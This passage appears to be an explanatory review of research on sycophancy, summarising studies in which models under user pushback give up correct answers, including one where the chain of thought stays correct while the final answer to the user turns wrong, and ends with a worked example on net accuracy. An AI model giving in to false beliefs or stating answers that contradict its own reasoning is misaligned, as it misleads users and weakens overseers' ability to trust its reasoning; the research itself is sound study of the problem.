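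Sometimes a model changes only what it tells the user. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when strong reasoning models gave in, their chain of thought most often remained correct through eight rounds of pressure and still ended with the right option, but they gave the user a wrong answer. Because a chain of thought is not a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer, researchers would also have to check the model's activations before concluding that it still held the correct one.

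Reasoning before replying does not always help a model resist a user's false belief. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested three models with users who stated a false belief. With reasoning, the Doubao model gave almost as many correct answers as it did when the user stated no false belief. In all three models, reasoning made correct answers less likely to become uncertain, but it also made uncertain answers more likely to change to the user's wrong answer.

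The most encouraging results come from *Room to Reconsider* (2026), which compared short replies with longer ones. When a model had no room to finish its reasoning, giving in to the user and correcting its own mistakes behaved like a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppressed the other. With enough room, they became separate tendencies, and the models corrected themselves more than they gave in. This differs from the result for short factual questions, perhaps because a model can find an arithmetic mistake by redoing the problem but can't work out a name or date it doesn't know.

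Whether pushback does harm overall also depends on how often the model was right before it. Suppose the model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and pushback leads it to correct 30 percent of its 20 wrong answers, a gain of six. If it also gives up 5 percent of its correct answers, it loses four and finishes with 82. If it gives up 10 percent, it loses eight and finishes with 78. A test that counted only the correct answers the model gave up would make pushback look harmful in both cases.
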